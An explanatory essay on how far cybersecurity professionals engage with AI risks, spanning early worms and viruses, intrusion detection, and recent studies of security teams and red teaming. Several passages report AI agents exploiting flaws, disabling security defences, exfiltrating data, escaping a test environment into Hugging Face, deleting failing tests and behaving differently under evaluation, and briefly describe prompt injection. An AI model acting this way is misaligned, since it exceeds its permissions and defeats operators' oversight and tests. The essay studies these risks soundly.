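# Cybersecurity experts and the risks of advanced AI: who engages, and why few do

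## Three kinds of AI threat, and what counts as engaging with them

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data against people who want to steal, damage or misuse them. Some specialists run the day-to-day defence of a company's or government agency's networks. Others hunt for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system should forbid. Incident responders come in after a break-in to find out what happened and get the intruder out, and academic researchers study attacks and defences in general. Unlike bridge engineers, who plan for wind and load, they all have to plan for people who will study a design and look for mistakes in it.

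Cybersecurity professionals have said rather little about machines that act against the wishes of the people who run them, though their training might seem to prepare them well for the subject. In *Securing the Frontier*, Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recalls that the release of ChatGPT raised fears of AI systems slipping their constraints, but that many people in cybersecurity worried more about how secure the AI companies and their models were, and what AI would do for attackers and defenders. She writes that, as a community, "we have been too slow or too disconnected" to prepare adequately. This is one person's informed impression, not based on a count, and how fair it is depends a good deal on which danger one has in mind.

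### The terms

Security work usually starts from a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that adversary can do. The adversary is traditionally a person or an organisation. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes attacks on AI systems in the same way, in terms of an asset (such as the model or its training data), an adversary who means harm (such as a criminal group or a disloyal employee), and a vulnerability the adversary can use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines threat modelling more broadly. Its definition also covers anticipating how a system could "otherwise cause harm", which allows for harm without an adversary.

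An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal on its own. A developer builds one by wrapping a language model in software that lets it run commands, open web pages or send messages, and that feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. Bengio and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) define agents in nearly the same words, and both stress that agents work with little or no human oversight. An agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does harm.

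Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, a coding agent told to make all the tests pass might delete the tests that fail.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues count only cases with "no clear path to regaining control", while *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about AI companies that turn their own research over to AI agents, also counts temporary losses. If an agent escaped its test environment for a weekend before its operators shut it down, only the second definition would apply. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that much of the literature never explains what control is. According to this paper, humans could lose control if AI caused enough disruption, even if no AI system gained control of anything,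 and misalignment is only one way this could happen.

AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems' own behaviour, including misalignment and loss of control. AI security is work on protecting AI systems from attackers. Researchers dispute where the line between the two runs, and some writers also use "AI security" to mean protecting people from AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines AI security to include using security techniques to contain AI agents that may be malicious.

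### Three kinds of threat

AI can give familiar kinds of attackers better tools. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime describes WormGPT and WolfGPT, language models deliberately released without safety guardrails so that users can generate malware scripts, password-stealing tools and grammatically perfect phishing emails. According to CTV News, an IBM report attributed one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026 to AI, and the FBI put Americans' losses to AI-related scams at more than $893 million in a year. "Driven by AI" is a loose description, though, and the same article notes that AI agents have so far extended existing methods such as phishing rather than produced wholly new ones.

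People can also attack AI systems. In 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and the theft of confidential AI technology. Gekker and colleagues cite this case and regard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as an especially attractive target, because they are the product of billions of dollars of research and whoever copies them has the model. Another form of attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will later read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

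Finally, AI systems can do harm without an attacker. Gekker and colleagues draw on research, which their references credit to the security firm Irregular, into agents given ordinary, harmless tasks. When they met an obstacle, these agents could exploit vulnerabilities, switch off security defences and find ways to get data past software meant to keep it in. Instructions to be creative, handle errors and make sure the task got done could be enough to cause this, without any instruction to attack. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies and employs several of the paper's authors, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The behaviour has also occurred outside controlled research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* states that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly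 isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

A quick way to sort cases is to ask who wanted the harm. If a person wanted it and used AI to cause it, it is an AI-assisted attack. If a person tampered with an AI system or stole it, it is an attack on AI. If nobody wanted the harm but the system caused it, there was no attacker. Some cases fit more than one category, such as when a hijacked agent goes further than the hijacker intended or a criminal's own agent misbehaves.

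Security institutions already draw similar distinctions. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, sought comments from AI developers, companies that deploy agents and computer security researchers. It listed adversarial attacks on models and planted backdoors, and separately listed the risk that "uncompromised models" could threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. It excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks as a different subject. A companion NIST notice refers to models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

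Trend Micro, a security company, sorts what it calls rogue AI into malicious, accidental and subverted types. It attributes the accidental type to human error or the limits of the technology, and lists misconfiguration, poor testing and careless permissions as causes. An AI safety researcher looking at the same event might start with the model's goal.

### Degrees of engagement

Experts can engage with any of these threats to different degrees. The lightest form is public comment, such as an interview, an article like Stifel's, a signature on an open letter or a reply to a government consultation. This takes an afternoon, and an outsider can infer little from it about how the person spends the rest of their time.

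Research requires more of an expert, who has to say what the danger is and look for evidence of it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) took a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats and applied it to AI. They list seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grade the overall situation from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and harm is widespread. Ritika Verma is a cybersecurity professional; Steven Kelly retired from the FBI and was senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology on the staff of the US National Security Council. The three found that all seven indicators had appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. They also conceded, in February 2026, that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control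 did not yet exist. Their case therefore rests on warning signs, and a reader can accept most of their evidence while doubting that those signs will lead to loss of control.

A change of practice means that a security team does something differently. It might add its own AI agents to the threat model as a possible source of harm, restrict what those agents can reach, record their actions or rehearse shutting them down. This degree of engagement is hard to identify because the same measures also protect against other threats. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, may keep an agent away from the payroll system only for fear that an outsider will hijack it. That restriction also limits the damage if the agent goes wrong by itself, but we can't infer from it whether the CISO has considered that possibility.

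The fullest form of engagement is a change of career, where someone leaves conventional security work for a job mainly about the behaviour of AI systems. Kelly's move from government to a think-tank post that covers both AI and digital infrastructure is a partial example.

Engagement, as defined here, does not require agreement. A security researcher who works through the case for loss of control and publishes a rebuttal has engaged with it more seriously than one who signs a letter warning about it and then returns to other work.

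The claim that few security experts engage with AI risk is plainly false for AI-assisted attacks. In a 2025 World Economic Forum report that Gekker and colleagues cite, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within the year, and their security staff have presumably noticed too. The claim is also hard to defend for attacks on AI. Trend Micro points to a list of the ten leading risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, and to a catalogue of attackers' tactics against AI systems from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. But practice lags behind interest, since only 37% of the organisations in the World Economic Forum's report had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

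The claim that few cybersecurity experts engage with AI risks is most defensible for harm without an attacker, though some experts do engage with it. Gekker and colleagues, whose employers include RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, name AI systems acting autonomously among the main new challenges for the field. Their panel of experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission systems for agents third in importance. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The exact ranks deserve little weight because the panel was small, with 14 people at its central workshop. Perhaps more telling, the paper defines such attacks as happening "at the direction of an attacker" and mentions attacks that no one directs only in a note.

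### What security expertise could add

The best argument for drawing security people into work on uncontrolled AI is that many of their methods work regardless of the intruder's motive. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' questions about deliveries and gives it credentials that open only the delivery records. If the agent requests the credit-card table, the database blocks the request, whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or the agent itself has decided that card numbers would help it finish the job. Security engineers call limiting access this way the principle of least privilege, and NIST lists it among the practices that organisations already borrow for agents. In their note on AI systems that attack without orders, Gekker and colleagues say that the vast majority of the work on attacker-directed systems would also help with these systems.

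They also expect the two professions to correct each other. Machine-learning researchers know how models behave and fail, and they think in terms of benchmarks and trends. Security practitioners look for ways to break into a particular system and prove that they work with a demonstration. Gekker and colleagues warn that a threat model may be too abstract to act on if security practitioners aren't involved, and too narrow to anticipate what comes next if machine-learning researchers aren't. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI alignment could also learn from security's use of overlapping layers of defence, red teams (groups authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses), and public databases where defenders pool what they know of attackers' methods.

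Sceptics doubt this on several grounds, the bluntest being that the danger comes from people. "It's the humans that we need to watch out for," Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told CTV News, calling AI "just the tool". The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime holds that loss of control has not arrived, and that stories of sinister AI usually come from a poor understanding of how these systems are trained. If that is right, security experts serve the public best by continuing to focus on criminals and spies. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to say that nothing has happened, although it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the people who set the agents up.

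Another objection is that the danger is real but security tools may not address it. Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob can recompute and compare. An eavesdropper who changes the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes. Neither method helps if Alice writes the wrong message to begin with, which is closer to the problem of misalignment. Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do in pursuit of a bad goal but doesn't change the goal.

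Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that practices such as red teaming have made companies' safety claims acceptable to the public, even though the tools test systems imperfectly and cannot guarantee their safety. If they are right, adding security experts could reassure the public without making AI much safer. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for a computing research body, Mackoul (2026) considers securing AI agents fundamentally different in many ways from past cybersecurity challenges.

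Most people who answered NIST's request took a position between these. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these are the views of people who already cared enough to write in.

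Some security methods need more adapting than others. Red-team results are useful only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites evidence that AI models are increasingly able to recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. Limits on access are less vulnerable to this problem. An agent that recognises a test still can't use a credential it doesn't have, unless there is a flaw in the system that guards the credential. Irregular's research suggests that agents will sometimes look for such flaws, and security professionals already work to find them first.

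## What security learned from worms, viruses and expert systems

Programs that travel between computers on their own are almost as old as computer networks. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, trace them to the early 1970s, when B. Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a demonstration program for the Arpanet, the network that preceded the internet. Creeper would start printing a file on one machine, stop, move to another machine and start running there. R. Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes also copied itself. Another program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

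The early self-copying programs didn't learn or plan, but some did things their creators hadn't intended, on machines their creators couldn't easily reach. Computer scientists therefore got some early practice with software that its creators had lost control of.

### The worms at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. They wanted to run large computations on the idle machines. Their worm ran as several segments, each on a different computer, and each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and selected one of the remaining segments to replace it. That segment checked the machines on the network in order until it found an idle one, which then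 restarted and loaded the worm program from that segment. Shoch and Hupp left out any code for using a local disk so that colleagues could trust the worm with their machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and the next morning they found dozens of machines dead. When anyone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again within moments. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment crashed on starting while the surviving segments kept looking for replacements. They couldn't tell which machines still had live segments, and some of the candidates were in locked rooms. But they had built in an emergency stop, out of what they call "an ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. A separate control program sent a special packet across the network that stopped every segment,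 leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

The worm replaced lost segments regardless of why they had been lost, so it could go wrong even without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone briefly disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, there are two worms occupying four machines instead of one worm occupying two.

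Shoch and Hupp responded by having segments exchange more information and by making a segment shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving messages from the rest. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past set limits. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. These are sensible controls, but the emergency stop worked only because the live segments still contained intact code for responding to it, which a hostile author would have had no reason to include.

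### Cohen's viruses and the limits of detection

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, began studying hostile programs that copy themselves in November 1983. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of a 1984 paper, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs with all of that person's permissions and can infect anything that person is allowed to change, without having to break in.

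Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours, hid it in a new program for displaying the structure of a Unix system, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He triggered every infection by hand and included no damaging code. In each of five trials, the virus gained full rights over the system in less than an hour, and the fastest took under five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments on their machine.

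In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a Univac computer that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, a military policy that stops secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. The policy lets information, including programs, flow upward. After 26 hours of computer time, he could show a virus moving from a lower security level to a higher one. He stressed that the virus used no flaw in the system and did only what the policy allowed. Patching the system would therefore not have stopped it.

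Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, which correctly classifies any program as a virus or not. An attacker can then write a program, P, that runs the detector on P. If the detector classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing; otherwise, P infects another program. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Alan Turing had used an argument of the same form in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

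The proof rules out a detector that is right about all programs, but not one that catches nearly every virus people actually write, or one that misses none because it blocks anything unfamiliar. Cohen gave the example of a virus that marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line. A defender can refuse to run files that begin that way, but the attacker can then change the mark to 123456, and the defender has to find out and adjust. Cohen thought that complete isolation would give complete protection, but that few people would accept it because they use computers to share things. As a partial remedy, he suggested statistical methods that would flag activity that was rare in normal use.

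### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes several ways the worm got into them. Many machines ran a mail program with a testing feature left on, which let a stranger send commands in place of a recipient's address. Another common program set aside 512 bytes of memory for a request but didn't check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the overflow made the machine run the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, trying users' names, then a list of 432 words, then the dictionary on the machine. Only two types of computer running versions of Unix were vulnerable.

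A worm that keeps reinfecting the same machines will soon slow them down enough for people to notice. Morris therefore had each new copy check whether another was already running on the machine. If one was, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. But according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, Morris worried that administrators would program their machines to report falsely that they already had the worm, so he added an exception. eWeek says the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported having it, while Spafford, who worked from the decompiled code, found that one copy in seven never checked and so became "immortal".

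One in seven was far too high a rate for the exception. A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. Had they all succeeded, the exception alone would have left about 32 permanent copies on that machine. The check also had faults. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that a copy that lost the toss didn't quit until it had gathered lists of targets and tried many passwords. On a busy machine, the check could also time out, leaving both copies running. The more overloaded a machine became, the worse it was at getting rid of copies, and each extra copy also looked for new machines to infect. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on the gateway machine rose to 100, when fewer than ten was normal at night.

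Unlike the PARC worms, Morris's worm had no emergency stop. Within hours of releasing it, Morris phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who sent a mailing list an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. The warning took more than a day to get through because machines were overloaded and administrators had disconnected their mail systems. Apart from not involving AI, the incident meets the broader definition of loss of control, which includes temporary losses.

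The number of infected machines is uncertain, though the usual figure is 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, trace that figure to a television interview. MIT staff told the crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own 2,000 were infected, which was "a pure guess", and reporters applied the 10% to all 60,000. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, gives the number as "up to 6,000" in *Computer Security* (1989). Spafford estimates that less than 5% of hosts were infected, which would mean fewer than 3,000. GAO found no permanent damage, and university experts had cleared most sites within two days, although a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

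Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue did most of that work, coordinating through personal contacts. At a review on 8 November, participants recommended a formal crisis centre but didn't set one up. A separate break-in to a military network on 29 November led DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its charter at first covered only the Arpanet and its military counterpart, and Spafford worried that other networks would set up rival teams.

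### Patches, prosecution and the longer view

This history can be read as teaching security professionals to treat runaway software as either a bug to patch or a crime with a human author to find. The response to the Morris worm fits that reading well. Berkeley's programmers published patches for the main flaws within two days. GAO set out to examine what affected the prosecution of virus crimes, and much of Spafford's account of the aftermath concerned who wrote the worm, why, and what punishment the author deserved. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to do damage. The law could thus deal with software that did more harm than its author intended,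 as long as it had an author who had acted unlawfully to begin with.

Eichin and Rochlis listed lessons for the future, including giving programs fewer privileges, keeping better logs and creating a central store of security fixes. The list doesn't cover how to control a self-copying program, though they had analysed the worm's faulty reinfection rule in detail. Leaving this out was reasonable. The worm couldn't invent a new attack when someone closed the holes it used, so closing them was enough. Network administrators also had little use for advice on how to write a worm that was easier to control.

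This reading fits the rest of the record less well. Nobody at PARC had committed a crime, and Shoch and Hupp treated their accident as a control problem, admitting that they didn't yet fully understand why some worms became unstable. Spafford blamed lapses in ethics as well as in security and warned that technical prevention alone would not solve the problem. NIST's official guidance, *Computer Viruses and Related Threats*, also went beyond patches, with chapters on educating users, monitoring systems and planning for emergencies.

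Cohen expected viruses and defences to evolve against each other, as diseases and their hosts do, with the eventual result "unclear in all but the simplest circumstances". He also wrote a simple virus that changed its own form as it spread. Eichin and Rochlis drew on biology too, arguing that a network with more varied machines would be harder to bring down. Few people were willing to pay for that sort of research at the time. Cohen told Lemos (2003), in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*, that the US National Science Foundation had turned down his request to study countermeasures because the subject "wasn't of current interest". The article's dating puts this at about 1987, a year before the Morris worm.

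Even Cohen did not foresee software that would form hostile plans of its own. He dismissed the idea that a virus might arise spontaneously, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards producing one by accident. In his model a program always acts as somebody's surrogate, so he did not distinguish between a program and its user. This was a fair assumption for the programs of the 1980s, and it meant that investigators could, in principle, trace anything a program did to a person.

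### AI as a defensive tool

While Cohen was testing viruses, other researchers were bringing AI into security to help defenders. The leading form of applied AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that reasons from rules drawn from human specialists. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed one that would monitor a computer for signs of misuse. She developed the model at SRI International, a research institute in California, where it became the basis for the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES).

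Denning assumed that someone who exploits a system will use it abnormally. An intruder guessing passwords will produce many failed logins, for example, and a spreading virus will rewrite program files more often than usual. The computer already kept records of who did what, to which file and when. Her model would turn those records into a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour, compare new activity with the profile, and apply rules for when to update the profile and when to alert a security officer. SRI's later versions of IDES also had rules describing known methods of attack.

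One of her tests flags any measurement more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its average. If a user opens an average of 30 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of four standard deviations triggers an alert when the count falls below 10 or rises above 50. Chebyshev's inequality, a result in statistics, guarantees that at most one measurement in 16 will fall outside those limits by chance, however the user's habits are distributed. The real rate is usually much lower, but that upper limit still allows about 62 false alarms in every 1,000 measurements, and somebody has to check each one. A patient intruder can also stay inside the limits, as Cohen had pointed out about statistical thresholds in general.

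Denning's method doesn't depend on knowing which flaw an intruder will use, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. In principle it could also catch a program that misbehaves without an attacker, since a sudden burst of file changes looks the same whatever caused it. But the profiles mainly described users, and the alerts went to a person whose job was to find intruders. IDES itself could do nothing on the network except report.

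In August 2016, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge put seven automated systems against each other in Las Vegas, with no human help allowed once play began. The organisers had written new programs with deliberate flaws, to run on a simplified operating system made for the contest. Each system had to find the flaws, patch its own copies of the programs and prove that it could exploit the copies its opponents were defending. A system lost points if a patch broke or slowed a program, so it could not win by switching everything off.

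Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, won DARPA's contest and its $2 million prize. It combined two established techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each possible path. DARPA presented the contest as a step towards faster defence, but because it was held in an isolated arena, it showed little about what such a system might do on an open network. The security writer Bruce Schneier and others later saw the contest as a warning. DARPA returned to automated defence with its AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025.

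Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention held in the same city that week. The organisers had adapted the competition to the same kind of programs. Mayhem finished last of 15, but the human teams were among the best in the world, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary security team would have beaten it.

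## How much security experts engage: the available evidence

The evidence below is indirect and doesn't give the percentage of security professionals who engage with loss of control. Some researchers interviewed security staff about the language models they use in their jobs, others compared what different kinds of red team publish, and a non-profit collected signatures for a statement about extinction. Measuring engagement directly would require asking a representative sample of security professionals what they had read, written or changed at work, as well as whether they were worried.

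Millions of people work in cybersecurity worldwide, so the percentage working on loss of control would probably be small in any case. Even 10,000 people would be less than 1% of the total. Most of the others have particular networks or products to look after, and few people in any profession work on its newest research problems. A more informative measure is therefore how much attention security staff give to loss of control compared with other dangers from AI.

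### Attackers who use AI

Many companies and government agencies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks and responds to intrusions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in such centres at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-team members and six managers, four of whom were chief information security officers. Nineteen were in the EU and six in the US. The interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses for language models in their work, drew a workflow that included one, argued against their own design and then rated a set of risks.

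Many of them felt they had little choice but to adopt the technology, because rival firms were investing in it and defenders had to keep pace with attackers. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of its incident response. One model helped sort alerts about accounts that logged in from two distant places at times too close together for anyone to have travelled between them. So the prospect of better-equipped attackers already affects what some of these centres build and buy.

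These 25 people were bound to be interested in AI, since the recruitment message described the subject and the researchers turned away three volunteers who had no experience with language models. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) found much less use of AI in another specialism. It surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who write up attacks so that other organisations can recognise them. Only five used machine learning for this and three used language models; most of the work was running scripts and reading through data. The practitioners thought AI could help with the hardest parts, but they doubted its reliability and worried about the privacy of the data they would have to give it.

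Neither team measured how much participants worried about criminals using AI. The World Economic Forum's finding about what organisations expected from AI is better evidence of such worry. Together with the interviews, it supports the view that concern about AI-assisted attacks is widespread, even though some specialists have barely begun to use AI themselves.

### Attacks on AI systems

Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks: false output (hallucination), bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance, and leaks of confidential data. They left out prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model works from) because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using models rather than ways to attack them. Participants kept bringing up those attacks anyway. This is better evidence of engagement than a high rating would have been, because the interviewers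 hadn't suggested the subject. One red-team member had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that gave access to all employees' salaries, and another wanted written response plans for attacks on language models.

Concern was more common than understanding. Many participants, including an engineer who used language models every day, admitted that they didn't understand what the models can do.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested three threat-modelling methods, which are used to plan for such attacks, on a real system in which language models read customers' emails and attachments and help to write market reports. They drew a diagram of the system's parts and the data moving between them, then used each method to identify threats to the parts that involved a language model. They compared the results with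 OWASP's list of ten leading risks, nine of which applied to this system. With the two best methods, they found threats in only four of those nine categories: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and requests that use up computing resources.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and picked the three threats they considered most valuable to have identified. They consistently chose prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

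These answers are weak evidence of what security experts would have named unprompted. The question was about threats the methods had found, which fell into only four categories, so the team left out just one. The seven were also developers, and the paper doesn't describe them as security specialists. Their answers suggest that developers can recognise attacks on AI as relevant once someone points them out.

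*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. The review found that the two groups worked mostly apart, with their own researchers, conferences and resources. None of the 69 cyber papers noted a team exploiting an AI component, while all 99 AI papers did. Cyber red teams ought to have adapted faster than most, since their job is to try whatever an attacker would. The AI papers left out several standard stages of a cyber exercise, including preparation with the client, scanning for ways in and exploiting flaws in ordinary software.

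Suppose a shop wants to test an AI agent that answers customers' questions. An AI red team might write messages designed to make the model break its rules, and a cyber red team might look for an unpatched server. A real attacker could combine these approaches by tricking the model and then exploiting a flaw in the database it is connected to. If each team tests only its own area, both may miss the combined attack.

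The contrast between none and all probably overstates the difference. Reviewers who sort papers into cyber and AI red teaming are likely to classify any paper about attacking a model as AI red teaming, which would produce much of this result automatically. Red teams also do a lot of confidential work for clients that never appears in a journal. The red-team member who accessed salary data through Copilot did something close to the work that was missing from all 69 papers. Sinha and colleagues also cite the review to support their own proposal to treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming.

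Even with those allowances, the published work of cyber red teams had hardly begun to cover attacks on language models as of 2025, although security staff who use the models know that such attacks happen and many take them seriously.

### Harm without an attacker

Participants in almost all of the interviews by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the worst of the five risks. One manager explained that staff who find that a model works in daily life might start to trust it at work too. They might skip a review because that is easier, then skip it again, until "the LLM makes more and more decisions, and we are not even noticing it". An analyst feared that centres would eventually train a generation of staff who couldn't do the job without language models.

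These worries are close to the kind of loss of control in which no AI system takes over, since a team that no longer checks its model's decisions has arguably begun to lose control of those decisions. But participants mostly feared that over-reliance would lead teams to miss an intrusion by a human attacker.

Participants also described harm with no attacker involved. The same manager said that a model kept flagging the centre's nightly backups as possible theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious and the model had no information about the backups. A model with the power to act could make the same kind of mistake and cut off a critical server or block a business partner. The participants' existing remedy was to have a person check the model's output before it took effect. About half of them attributed such errors to missing context about the organisation and its systems.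 That is a sensible explanation for a wrongly flagged backup, but it gives nobody a reason to ask whether a model might pursue a goal its operators don't share.

None of the five preset risks covered that possibility. The researchers invited participants to name other risks, but added only one further category to their results, attacks on the models. The possibility's absence from the results is weak evidence that participants were indifferent to it, because they were mostly discussing models that summarise reports or sort alerts, and few wanted a model to make decisions without human approval. The last interviews also took place about three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the answers might be different now.

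In the threat-modelling study, none of the three methods found a threat in OWASP's category of excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a language model more freedom to act than is safe, and of OWASP's ten categories it is the closest to an agent that causes damage on its own initiative. A security team that relied on these methods would not have been prompted to consider it. The developers gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding threats that arise from how people and technology interact. The researchers place excessive agency in that group, so the developers may have noticed that something was missing. However, the result comes from one system, and the researchers left out doubtful cases when they matched threats to OWASP's categories.

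Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, discuss misalignment in a few sentences. They note that it differs from the usual threat models because the software becomes the adversary, and they compare it to a disloyal employee. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios, but that the concern might grow as agents became more capable. The incidents of 2026 have made the first part of that judgement harder to defend.

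At the end of that discussion, the paper advises cyber red teams to estimate the value of a client's AI systems, consult specialists on subjects such as psychological harm and weapons, and protect testers from disturbing material. None of this advice is about misalignment. The paper later suggests testing for rare and emergent behaviour, which could reveal some misalignment. It counts as engagement, but it would change little in how a red team deals with a misaligned agent.

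On this evidence, security staff engage a good deal with AI that makes mistakes and much less with AI that might pursue the wrong goal. The second point is tentative because none of these researchers asked them about it directly.

### Signatures on the extinction statement

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2024 its web page displayed about 690 names, with a button to show more.

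Seven of those 690 people had jobs in cybersecurity. They included Roberto Baldoni, former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency; Vijay Bolina, the CISO of Google DeepMind; and Daniel Cuthbert, who led cybersecurity research at the bank Santander. Another five are known for work in security, though their listed titles don't show it: Martin Hellman, who helped invent public-key cryptography; Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on security; and the computer scientists Dawn Song, Giovanni Vigna and Roman Yampolskiy. These 12 people make up just under 2% of the names. A more generous count might include privacy researchers and executives of security software companies, but even doubling the total would leave it below 4%.

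For comparison, more than 20 of the 690 had "philosophy" in their job titles, and philosophy is a far smaller profession. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists nine groups who had joined the AI experts, including ethicists, economists and climate scientists. Computer security experts aren't among them, although the release later describes Song as the most cited scholar in computer security.

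The comparison may reflect the organisers' contacts as much as anyone's opinions. The Center was looking for AI scientists and other notable figures, not ordinary network defenders. The list also doesn't record who declined to sign or who never heard about the statement. It can therefore show that some prominent security specialists were willing to sign, but not what proportion of the profession would have.

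A signature also reveals little about the person who gave it. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, but this establishes only that each person agreed to one sentence. That sentence is deliberately short and doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Someone who feared an AI-assisted attack, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, could sign it as readily as someone who feared loss of control. Signatories may also have emphasized different parts of the sentence. Schneier later wrote that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

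Some signatories still work on conventional defence. Vigna, for example, co-wrote with Vasan and others *A SoK for SoCs*, which tested whether language models could help analysts extract and share evidence of ordinary malware attacks.

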